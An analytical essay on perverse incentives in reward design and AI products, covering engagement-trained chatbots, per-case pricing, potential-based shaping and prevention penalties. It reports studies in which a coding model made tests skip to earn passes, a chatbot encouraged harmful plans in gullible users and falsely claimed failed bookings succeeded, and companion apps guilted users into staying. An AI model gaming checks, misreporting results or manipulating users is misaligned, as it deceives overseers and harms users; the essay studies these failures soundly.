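Coding agents have a more obvious opportunity than maths models to make work for themselves, and in one documented case a coding model got credit for work it had left undone. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model in training on programming tasks learned to end a program before all the tests had run, or to make the tests skip themselves, so that the grader recorded a pass for code that didn't work.

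This happened in training, not in a product, and the model gained nothing from leaving the fault unfixed. Working code would have earned the same reward but was harder to write. The case resembles the cleaning robot that closes its eyes, and the right response is better tests.

The more serious suspicion is that a coding agent might plant faults so that it can earn credit for repairing them. In many training set-ups, it has no chance to learn this. The agent repairs code that somebody else has broken and the attempt ends, so a fault it leaves in the code can't earn reward later. The incentive exists only if the agent works on the same code over many tasks, earns reward for each repair, and is trained with a method that credits the earlier edit with the later reward.

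If an agent breaks something one day and repairs it the next, that is weak evidence that it plants faults to earn credit for fixing them, even if its operator pays for both days, because incompetence could produce the same record. One could test for an incentive by comparing code that the agent expects to earn credit for repairing with code that it will never see again. More faults in the first would point to an incentive. Without a comparison of this kind, the claim that a deployed agent plants faults for credit is speculation.

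## Products that earn more while the user's problem lasts

A company that sells a coding agent may profit from faults even if the agent has no reason to plant them. If customers pay for each repair, the company earns more from a program that keeps breaking.

An app that helps people who sleep badly might cost $20 a month. The seller loses a customer when someone starts to sleep well, so it has a financial interest in lasting insomnia. The company also trains the app's model on some measure, perhaps the ratings users give after each conversation. The monthly fee can affect the model's advice only if it plays a part in the model's training or instructions. People who distrust such products often overlook this and argue directly from the fee to bad advice.

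A subscription fee can influence a model's advice if the company trains the model on something that rises with revenue, such as time spent in the app. The company can also test several versions of the model and keep the one that loses the fewest subscribers, or instruct the model to keep people talking. But a company that charges a subscription may still train for accurate advice, and a model trained to hold people's attention may do so by being pleasant to talk to rather than by prolonging their problems.

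### When a seller gains from a lasting problem

Suppose customers stay with the sleep app for an average of 4 months if its advice is good, and then leave because they are cured. If the advice is bad, they stay for an average of 10 months before they recover or give up. The seller earns $80 per customer with good advice and $200 with bad advice.

Reputation can make good advice more profitable than bad advice. If each cured customer brings in r new ones on average, and these do the same in turn, one original customer is worth 80/(1 − r) dollars, which reaches $200 when r is 0.6. Good advice therefore earns more if every ten cures bring in more than six new customers and the worse app brings in none. Competition can have the same effect, because a seller of bad advice earns nothing from people who have moved to a better app. A warranty can too, because long subscriptions stop being profitable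 if the seller refunds everyone who still sleeps badly after six months.

Reputation, competition and warranties all depend on someone being able to tell whether the app works. Sleep gets better and worse for many reasons, so customers may credit the app with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Competition also requires a rival that cures people faster, and there may not be one if every seller charges by the month.

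Economists call a service a *credence good* when the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, and the customer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. In 2006, Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer set out the conditions under which prices can keep such a seller honest. If customers can at least check which repair they received, a mechanic can set prices so that a new fuse and a new engine bring the same profit, and then gains nothing by recommending the engine to someone who needs a fuse. But the mechanic still profits if the car comes back next month. Removing that incentive requires a warranty under which the mechanic repairs the same fault again for free.

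AI agents also tend to have more information about their work than the people they work for. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the economics of delegation to AI agents and argues that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work well on agents that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret.

A seller's interest can also affect which products exist. Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder argued that a drug company can earn more from a treatment than from an equally effective preventive, because people differ in their risk of falling ill. Suppose that 20 people have a 50% chance of getting an illness, 80 people have a 5% chance, and a cure is worth $1,000 to anyone who is ill. About 14 people fall ill, so the company can earn $14,000 from a cure. If people value a preventive in proportion to their risk, it is worth $500 to each person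 in the first group and $50 to each person in the second. A company that charges everyone the same price can then earn at most $10,000 from it, by charging $500 and selling only to the first group.

A preventive is worth $500 to each person at high risk and $50 to each person at low risk. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it can sell 20 doses at $500 or 100 doses at $50, so it earns at most $10,000. If everyone had the same 14% risk, the preventive would earn $14,000, as much as the treatment. The company earns less from prevention because people who know they are at low risk won't pay much until they are ill. This gives it a reason to develop the treatment, but no reason to make the treatment work badly.

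### From revenue to training

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described training a small reward model for the app to predict whether a user would keep writing after a given reply. In the simplest version, they labelled the last reply of each conversation a failure and all earlier replies successes. The chatbot then wrote four possible replies each time, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted chance of keeping the user writing.

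These labels create an incentive to leave the user's question unresolved, even though they cover only the next message. A reply counts as a failure if it ends the conversation, whether it bored the user or answered their question completely.

In a 30-day test on new users, the researchers compared three such rewards with the same chatbot without any:

| What the small model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
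|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace hardly lengthened conversations, but it brought back about twice as many additional users as rewarding long conversations did. So a company that earns money from returning users has some reason to give them satisfying replies.

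If a company runs 30-day comparisons like this one and keeps whichever version retains the most users, it selects for long-term effects that no single training label captures. The model doesn't need to plan a month ahead for this to happen. However, Irvine and colleagues used the reward only to pick replies and did not retrain the chatbot on it. They also did not measure users' problems, and people who chat for entertainment may not have one to solve.

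User ratings have a different weakness. They can favour whatever pleases people at first. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions *relationship-seeking* (warm, personal and aimed at building a bond) and others reserved.

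In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the reserved ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They rated both about equally helpful throughout. A company that trains on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much its regular users value warmth.

### Approval from susceptible users

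In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to win users' approval in simulated conversations. Another language model played the users and gave the chatbot a thumbs up or down. Some of these users wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave a thumbs up if the chatbot supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged them.

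The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward such encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions, which portrayed them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would probably have judged the chatbot a success.

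In another set of conversations, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead discouraged users from making the trip.

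These experiments show that training on approval can make a user's problem worse or hide it, but not that the chatbot gained from a lasting problem. The conversations about drugs and theft lasted a single exchange, so a user whose addiction continued could not come back and earn the chatbot more reward. In the booking conversations, the tool had already failed, so the chatbot had no working solution to withhold. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was unstable and did not make the chatbot noticeably more harmful than training over one or two.

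In a closer test, the same simulated users would return over many sessions, like the hypothetical AI therapist's patients, and their cravings would grow or fade depending on the advice they got. The experiments also involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic.

### Apps that delay a goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extras and advertising, so their sellers gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and sent a prepared goodbye after four exchanges with the companion. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting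 that they would miss something if they left.

On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies tried to keep the user from leaving, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. None did on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that companion apps try to keep users from leaving when their sellers earn more from longer use, but Flourish also has a different purpose from the other apps.

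Chai's result weakens the case that engagement training produced the messages discouraging users from leaving. The company had published a method for rewarding continued conversation, yet its app had the lowest rate of these messages among the five apps that sent any. Chai may have changed its method after 2023. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training or the developers' instructions produced the messages.

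An experiment tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. After a 15-minute chat with an AI companion, 1,161 American adults said goodbye. When the companion simply wished them well, they sent 0.23 further messages on average and left after 16 seconds. When it said there was one more thing it wanted to tell them, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity helped to explain the difference, but enjoyment did not. About three-quarters of the people who kept writing after any of the manipulative messages repeated that they wanted to leave.

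A further experiment suggests that reputation can restrain sellers from using the crudest message but not the most effective one. Another 1,137 people read an imaginary companion app's reply to a user's goodbye and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply and 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm. It was only 43 after the message that kept people longest, in which the companion said it had one more thing to tell the user.

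All of this is evidence of longer use. Many participants did not want the extra 82 seconds, but nobody measured whether the added time left a problem unsolved.

### Whether loneliness lasts longer

To show that a chatbot prolongs loneliness, a study has to find that people who use it stay lonely longer than similar people who don't. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university that comes close to making this comparison. The researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence in a diary. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness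 Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

The chatbot therefore did no better or worse than a diary on loneliness, though it did improve students' mood. It could still prolong loneliness if people used it instead of talking to each other. The trial doesn't show whether they do, because the researchers chose each student's activity. The chatbot also wasn't especially good at retaining users. Having a human partner reduced loneliness, and the students in that group were the most likely to continue their activity after the study.

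*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. The trial lasted 21 days and had 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

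The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is larger and gives more reason for concern. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions increased people's desire for future AI companionship by about 6 points out of 100 compared with the reserved versions, and increased their sadness when conversations ended by a similar amount. Yet the two groups did not differ measurably in emotional or social health. A company could therefore increase demand for its product without making users less lonely, although users of the relationship-seeking versions were no lonelier than the others.

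In one comparison from the same experiment, however, people who talked to the model about emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who talked about politics. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation all month, so the difference may have arisen because the political conversations helped. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to have one conversation or many.

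In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers accounted for participants' starting scores. However, participants chose how long to chat, and some may have chatted more because their month was going badly. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

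Most of these participants were not especially isolated, and companions might help people who are. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work in which a companion reduced loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomized trials with 190 participants and found no significant reduction in loneliness, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm.

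Overall, the trials give little support to the claim that chatbots make loneliness last longer. They also can't show what effect a seller's financial interest has, because the researchers decided how the chatbots behaved and nobody's revenue depended on whether participants stayed lonely.

### Paying per resolved case

Some companies sell AI customer-service agents at a price per resolved case. Like a bounty on rats, this pricing pays the seller nothing for preventing a case.

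Suppose an online shop pays $1 for each case its AI customer service agent resolves. If a confusing delivery page leads 1,000 customers a month to ask where their parcel is, the agent's seller earns $1,000. A clearer page would reduce the number of questions to 200 and the seller's income to $200, so the seller has no financial reason to suggest it. The shop can still fix the problem itself, because it controls the page and can count the questions, and it would save $800 a month by doing so. The seller's incentive becomes a problem when only the agent can detect that so many customers are asking the same question, for example because nobody at the shop reads their messages any more.

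The definition of a resolved case also matters. If a case counts as resolved when the customer stops replying, the seller earns as much from someone who gave up as from someone it helped. If the customer who gave up returns a week later with the same question, the seller may be paid twice for a problem it didn't solve the first time. Training on immediate satisfaction could lead to this, as the chatbot that falsely claimed its bookings had gone through shows, because a customer may learn the truth only after the case is closed. A contract could prevent the second payment by making repeat questions free for a month.

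An agent whose training scores each case separately isn't rewarded for getting more questions next month. If those questions aren't prevented, the more likely reason is the company that sells the agent, which might never build a feature that reports recurring complaints to the shop.

Charging per case shows how the seller gains from more cases, but not whether this changes its behaviour. One could test that by comparing shops that pay per case with similar shops that pay a flat fee, measuring the number of questions per order, how often customers return with the same question, and how many recurring causes the seller reports. The number of resolved cases would be misleading, since a seller that prevents nothing will have more cases to resolve.

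## Paying for the problem's absence

A shop could remove its customer-service seller's interest in confused customers by paying for days without complaints instead of for resolved cases. The owner of the cleaning robot can do much the same by charging it for dirt. Suppose the robot loses d points for every step on which the floor is dirty, including the step it spends cleaning. Emptying the bin still costs k, but the mess now earns a − c − d one step later, so recreating the problem pays only when

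γ(a − c − d) > k

With the earlier numbers (a = 10, c = 1, k = 2, γ = 0.9), the robot stops making messes once the charge d exceeds about 6.8.

A charge of 7 still leaves the robot better off when other people bring in dirt, because each of their messes earns it 10 − 1 − 7 = 2 points. If a clean floor gets dirty with probability p at each step, the return from a clean floor is

V(clean) = γp(a − c − d) / [(1 − γ)(1 + γp)]

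The robot's return rises with p as long as d is below a − c, which is 9 here. A doormat that cuts p from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the return from 3.1 to 1.7 when d is 7, but raises it from −4.6 to −2.5 when d is 12. An owner who tests the charge only by watching the bin would therefore set it too low.

The owner can also drop the payment for cleaning and keep only the charge. A robot that cleans a dirty floor then loses d + c once, while a robot that never cleans loses d at every step, or d/(1 − γ) in total. If no new dirt arrives, cleaning is better when

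c < γd/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the robot will do any job that costs less than nine times the charge. With γ at 0.99, the limit rises to 99 times the charge. Looking further ahead therefore makes the robot willing to move heavier cupboards, whereas under payment per solution it made the bin trick more attractive. A robot with γ = 0 never cleans, because it owes the charge for the current step whether or not it cleans.

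If dirt keeps arriving, the limit on c falls to γd/[1 − γ(1 − p)]. With p at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the robot cleans only if c is less than about 1.6 times the charge d. It may leave a busy entrance hall dirty, but only because c is too high for a result that doesn't last. It gains from a doormat and also from more drastic ways of keeping dirt out.

Over a run of fixed length, giving a robot one point for each clean step is equivalent to deducting one point for each dirty step, because the two schemes always differ by one point per step. But if the robot can affect how long it runs, the extra point matters. A robot that loses points on a floor it can't clean gains from being switched off, while a robot that earns points for clean floors gains from staying on. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, make the general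 point that adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when a run can end early.

### Compassion and pain

Moral philosophers have discussed a similar limit on the value of responding well to something bad. In *Value Theory* (2014), Thomas Hurka grants that compassion for another person's pain is good, but argues that it "cannot be as good as the pain is evil", so having both the pain and the compassion is not better than having neither. He likewise holds that it isn't better to have a vicious impulse and feel ashamed of it than to have no such impulse. More generally, he claims that the value of a virtuous attitude is always smaller in magnitude than that of the particular thing it is directed at.

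In the robot's terms, the claim is that a is smaller than d. Without costs or discounting, the robot has an incentive to recreate the problem exactly when a > d. If compassion were worth more than the pain was bad, someone could improve the world by hurting people and then feeling sorry for them.

Hurka is ranking states of the world rather than designing incentives. Compassion also need not end the pain, whereas the robot earns its payment by removing the dirt. His limit applies to each attitude separately. He considers the possibility that an attitude has up to half the value of its object. At half, three people's compassion for one pain would be worth one and a half times as much as the pain is bad, unless another rule limits the total. Similarly, an owner who pays separately for finding a mess, sweeping it up and reporting it could keep each payment below the charge but still pay more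 than the charge in total.

*Virtue is a Great Moral Good* rejects the limit, defending the Aristotelian view that the value of virtue is different from, and in some sense greater than, the value of states of affairs. An Aristotelian could still object to hurting people in order to pity them, because someone who does that isn't virtuous. That objection doesn't apply to a robot that earns the same 10 points for cleaning up a mess whoever made it.

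### Progress rewards that cancel out

Penalizing a robot for dirt sets the goal of a clean floor but does little to help the robot learn how to clean, so a designer may still want to add rewards for progress. The theorem of Ng and colleagues describes a form of progress reward that a robot cannot accumulate by going in circles.

The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher the closer the state is to the goal. Moving from s to the next state s′ earns an extra reward of

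F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this adds to the return, take a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term, so after T steps all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to nothing as the run goes on. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Since this holds for every possible run, it also holds on average when the outcome depends on chance. Every policy's return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount:

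V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

The extra rewards don't change the ranking of policies, which proves the theorem. The best policy is still the best, and a nearly optimal policy is still nearly optimal. Without discounting, the proof also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state with a potential of 0.

In the office, let a clean floor have a potential of 10 and a dirty one a potential of 0, with γ at 0.9.

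| What happens in one step | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| A dirty floor stays dirty | 0 |
| A dirty floor becomes clean | 9 |
| A clean floor stays clean | −1 |
| A clean floor becomes dirty | −10 |

Starting from a dirty floor, a robot that cleans once and leaves the floor alone gets 9 points, then loses 1 at every later step. A robot that cleans and then empties its bin also gets 9 points, but loses 10 one step later. In both cases the discounted losses total 9, so both robots end up with 0, the same as a robot that never cleans.

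So these rewards give the robot no reason to make a mess or to clean one up. The reason to clean up has to come from the *base reward*, to which the designer adds extra rewards such as the charge d. Müller and Kudenko similarly conclude that, in tasks with a goal, this kind of shaping cannot create the incentive to finish.

The cancellation also explains why Gao and colleagues' Delta fix stopped models from padding their reasoning, and it suggests a safer use for the values that make the system stall in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example. If the designer uses a state's value as a potential instead of adding it to the reward at every step, the system receives that value on arrival, gets almost nothing for staying, and loses it on returning to the common state. In the long run, the extra rewards add exactly 0 to the average reward per step.

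Ng and colleagues also show that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of extra reward is safe, though others can be safe in particular environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

### Paying only for improvements

A designer may prefer to reward progress without punishing setbacks, since a system that is still learning has many of them. The extra reward is then the increase in Φ when Φ rises, and 0 otherwise. On a loop that ends where it began, the increases and decreases in Φ are equal, so the system earns half of the total movement. In the office, cleaning a floor and dirtying it again moves Φ up by 10 and down by 10 and earns 10 points, the same as payment per solution with a = 10.

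Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rider had a reward of this type, since it was not penalised for riding away from the goal. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the difference directly. Their agent starts in one corner of a small grid, sees only the squares near it, and has to reach the opposite corner through a single gap in a wall or in a line of lava. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, and stepping into the lava ends the attempt with no reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared four reward schemes, with ten training runs for each scheme on each task.

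| Extra reward | Final success, wall | Final success, lava | Early runs that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 97% | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest path | 98% | 93% | 28.9% |
| Improvements in straight-line distance only | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |

None of the 20 agents that were rewarded only for improvements learned either task. In runs that reached the limit of 324 steps, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 points of extra reward. The whole distance from start to goal was worth 1 point, so they had moved toward the goal by about eleven times that distance in total and moved back nearly as far. Agents with a potential based on the same distance collected at most 2.5 points in such runs.

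This is better evidence than the bicycle or the boat that trained systems will undo their progress to be rewarded for it again. The agents had to step back as often as they stepped forward, and the second and fourth schemes differed only in the form of the reward. The tasks were small, though, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar used only one learning algorithm with one set of parameters.

### Hunger and thirst

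Animals face a version of the same design problem. If eating were rewarding regardless of need, an animal could gain from getting hungry, just as the robot gains from a dirty floor. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes that the brain instead rewards the reduction of a need. Need, D, is the distance between the body's state and its ideal state, across variables such as temperature and blood sugar. The reward at each step is D before the step minus D after it. Drinking is therefore rewarding when it reduces thirst, and getting thirsty produces a negative reward as large as the positive reward for quenching the same thirst.

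Adding up the discounted rewards and collecting the terms for each D gives

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, the need it starts with, so when γ is below 1, the policy that earns the most reward is the one that keeps total discounted need lowest.

This looks like the theorem of Ng and colleagues with Φ = −D, but their formula would give D₀ − γD₁ for the first step. Keramati and Gutkin's reward omits the γ, so it is lower by (1 − γ)D₁. It is therefore potential-based shaping plus a small penalty for every step on which the need persists, and that penalty is what gives the animal a reason to eat.

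An owner could use the same rule in the office by giving the robot 10 points whenever the floor becomes clean and deducting 10 whenever it becomes dirty. With γ at 0.9 and no other penalties, a robot that starts on a dirty floor gets 10 points if it cleans once and keeps the floor clean, 5.3 if it keeps dirtying and cleaning it, and 0 if it never cleans. The robot would also gain from a doormat, because it loses 10 points when the floor becomes dirty, no matter who brings in the dirt.

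Discounting is necessary for this result. Keramati and Gutkin show that with γ = 1, only the first and last states affect the total reward, so a policy that lets the need grow dangerously large and then removes it does as well as one that keeps it small throughout. A robot rewarded this way over a working day could leave the office dirty until just before closing time. A penalty for each dirty step avoids this problem.

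The theory also accounts for prevention. In a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use, researchers gave animals a daily signal followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got only the signal, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents with the homeostatic reward learned the same response, because preventing the drop avoided a loss. If they had instead been rewarded for each drop they corrected, they would have done better to get cold and then warm up.

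Keramati and Gutkin also consider food that is rewarding in itself, which adds a bonus T to every meal. If need is the squared distance from the ideal level and a meal raises the level by K, the bonus has the same effect as raising the ideal level by T/(2K). With a bonus of 40 and meals of size 10, for example, the animal eats as if its ideal level were 2 units higher. They explain overeating this way. In the same way, an owner could spoil a well-designed charge by adding a bonus for each job.

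Discounting also has a drawback, since it favours putting problems off. With γ at 0.9, a mess seven steps from now counts for less than one today, even if it is twice the size. A robot could therefore choose a quick repair that fails badly next week. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals will similarly prefer an outcome that reduces a need to come before one that increases it, even when the total effect is the same in either order.

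### How a run ends

Potential-based rewards work because the system eventually gives back the points it received for reaching a good state. When a run stops, there is no next step at which to give them back. Suppose a cleaning robot's potential is higher when the dirt is in neat piles. If the robot keeps those points when the run ends, it has a reason to leave neat piles on the floor.

The usual solution is to set the potential of the last state to 0, which takes the points back as the run ends. Müller and Kudenko do this for runs that stop at a time limit as well as those that reach a final state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential in place at the time limit and calculate how much difference it could make. With γ at 0.99, the leftover term is at most 4% of the largest potential after 324 steps, but could be 82% after 20.

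Setting the last potential to 0 can also mislead an inexperienced agent. In the grid tasks, the potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Stepping into lava ended the run and set the potential to 0. Under the straight-line potential, stepping into lava halfway along the path earned about 0.5 points, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole run, dying in lava and reaching the goal bring the same total extra reward, so lava is never the best choice. But early in training the agents had not yet learned what came later, and the straight-line potential more than doubled the share that died.

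### A wrong base reward and dirt that nobody records

The guarantee preserves whatever policy is best under the base reward, even one the designer would hate. If the base reward still gives 10 points for each cleaning and subtracts nothing for dirt, the robot's best policy is still to empty the bin over and over, whatever potential the designer adds. An owner who knows the progress rewards are safe may therefore trust a flawed base reward.

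A different weakness of the charge d is that it applies only to dirt that somebody measures. If an inspection finds a mess only half the time, the average charge is halved, and it takes a charge of about 13.6 to stop a robot that also receives 10 points per cleaning from making messes. No charge is large enough to stop a robot that can make a mess and clean it up between two inspections.

If the robot is no longer rewarded for each cleaning, it has no incentive to make messes, since a mess that nobody sees earns it nothing and takes work to make and clean up. But it may still gain from hiding existing dirt. Pushing dust under a carpet stops the penalty as effectively as removing it, so the robot will do that whenever it takes less work and the owner doesn't look under carpets. The robot also has no reason to avoid harms the penalty doesn't cover, such as sweeping the dust into the neighbour's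 office.

Rewarding an agent for a problem's absence therefore replaces the incentive to preserve the problem with an incentive to conceal it. This is worthwhile where the problem can be measured independently of the agent. For example, the shop could survey a random sample of its customers instead of counting the complaints that its agent records.

### Effects on learning

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) proved that, for several common algorithms, potential-based rewards have the same effect on learning as changing the system's starting estimates of how much reward each action will bring. They give the system a first guess, which experience then corrects. Learning can be much faster or slower depending on how good that guess is.

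Even a perfect potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid such a potential, the true value of every state. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were all 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

They also describe how a small improvement can lose reward when a job is nearly finished. Suppose the potential is the percentage of the floor that is clean, and γ is 0.99. Cleaning another half a percent earns about 0.4 points when 10% of the floor is clean, but loses about 0.4 when 90% is clean, because discounting takes more from a high potential. The best policy is still to finish, since stopping at 90% loses even more. But a robot that has only begun to learn may get discouraging rewards for the last part of the work.

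In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, the shortest-path potential helped most where agents without it couldn't find the gap in the lava. It was less reliable on the wall task when the agent's view was narrower. Three of ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned the task, although every run without extra rewards learned it. In the failed runs, looping until time ran out earned more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this was the cause and shifted the potential so that reaching the goal earned more, but two of ten new runs failed in the same way, so the cause is still unknown. Their training method also rescaled rewards during training, which makes some of the mathematics only approximate. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists rescaling among several features of modern training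 that complicate the guarantee.

Removing the incentive to collect extra rewards can also remove their usefulness. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations in Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which an agent had stayed on top of a ladder. It tested three earlier methods that keep bonuses from changing which policy is best, for example by subtracting all the bonuses at the end of a run or by phasing them out during training. None did better than the plain bonus, which has no such guarantee. The paper's own method did better than the plain bonus by changing it only where it would alter which action is best. However, the method identifies those cases using the agent's own estimates of future reward, which may be wrong.

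The strongest practical argument for potentials is that they limit the damage from a bad progress measure. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had a small AI model compare pairs of images and judge which was closer to a goal, such as opening a microwave. They trained a scoring model on these judgments and used its scores in simulated robot tasks, either directly as an extra reward or as a potential. The base reward was one point for every step on which the object was in the right position, so it rewarded a lasting result.

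The direct reward interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks, while the potential sped up learning on all five compared with the base reward alone. On two further tasks, the potential did no harm even though the judgments were no better than chance. In a separate test on one of these tasks, opening a door, the researchers replaced the judgments with ones that were always wrong. The robots started more slowly but learned to open the door. If the base reward had been wrong instead, they would have learned the wrong task.

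## Excessive prevention and undone solutions

A robot that loses points whenever the floor is dirty has an incentive to keep dirt out, but the owner may not like how it does so. The robot could lay a doormat, but locking the front door would keep out more dirt.

### What permanent prevention is worth

Suppose a clean floor gets dirty with probability p at each step, and each mess costs the robot h points in charges and cleaning. To keep the sum simple, let the robot clear each mess within the step in which it appears. From the next step on, its expected losses are

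γph + γ²ph + γ³ph + … = γph/(1 − γ)

Anything that permanently keeps dirt out saves the robot this whole sum. With p = 0.1, h = 2 and γ = 0.99, that is 19.8 points, about ten times the points lost to a single mess. The sum falls to 1.8 points at γ = 0.9 and rises to about 200 at γ = 0.999.

A doormat that halves p saves 9.9 points, while a locked door saves all 19.8. If each takes one point of effort, the robot chooses the lock. The lock also keeps staff from reaching their desks, but the robot's objective covers only dirt. If the lockout takes 5 points per step from the owner, the owner loses about 500 points while the robot saves about 20.

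The owner could penalize the robot for locking people out. A small penalty would be enough, since the lock saves the robot only ph, or 0.2 points, per step. But the owner would have to anticipate both the lock and whatever the robot would do instead, such as covering the carpet with plastic sheeting or setting off the fire alarm every morning. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) points out that an action can have so many effects that nobody can write a penalty for every bad one.

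Prevention can also remove problems that people want to keep. The online essay *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* argues that AI could destroy much of what people value by "aggressively solving everyone's problems", because overcoming obstacles is part of a good life. One reader replied that people tackle some problems for the solution and others for fun, and that no sane person would refuse to press a button that eliminated cancer. An objective that counts unsolved problems does not distinguish problems like cancer from problems like crosswords, which people enjoy solving.

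### A goal that is never certain

Asking for a single finished job may not prevent excessive prevention, because it limits what the robot can gain but not necessarily what it will do. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined a system whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Its evidence that it has made them, such as its own count, is fallible, so it can never be completely certain. Making more paperclips or counting them again slightly raises the probability of success. If the system has no other goal, even a tiny increase justifies using any amount of resources.

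Suppose a robot values a clean office at 100 points and, after cleaning it, estimates a 1% chance that some dirt remains. Each further round of inspection and cleaning halves that chance. The first round is worth 0.5 points, the second 0.25, and the nth 1/2ⁿ. If there is no penalty for extra rounds, the robot never stops. If each round carries a penalty of 0.01 points, it stops after six, because the seventh is worth less than 0.008.

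The argument applies to systems that plan to achieve a state of the world. If a robot instead aims only to receive a single reward from a sensor, and that reward can't be revoked, it gains nothing from further inspections after receiving it.

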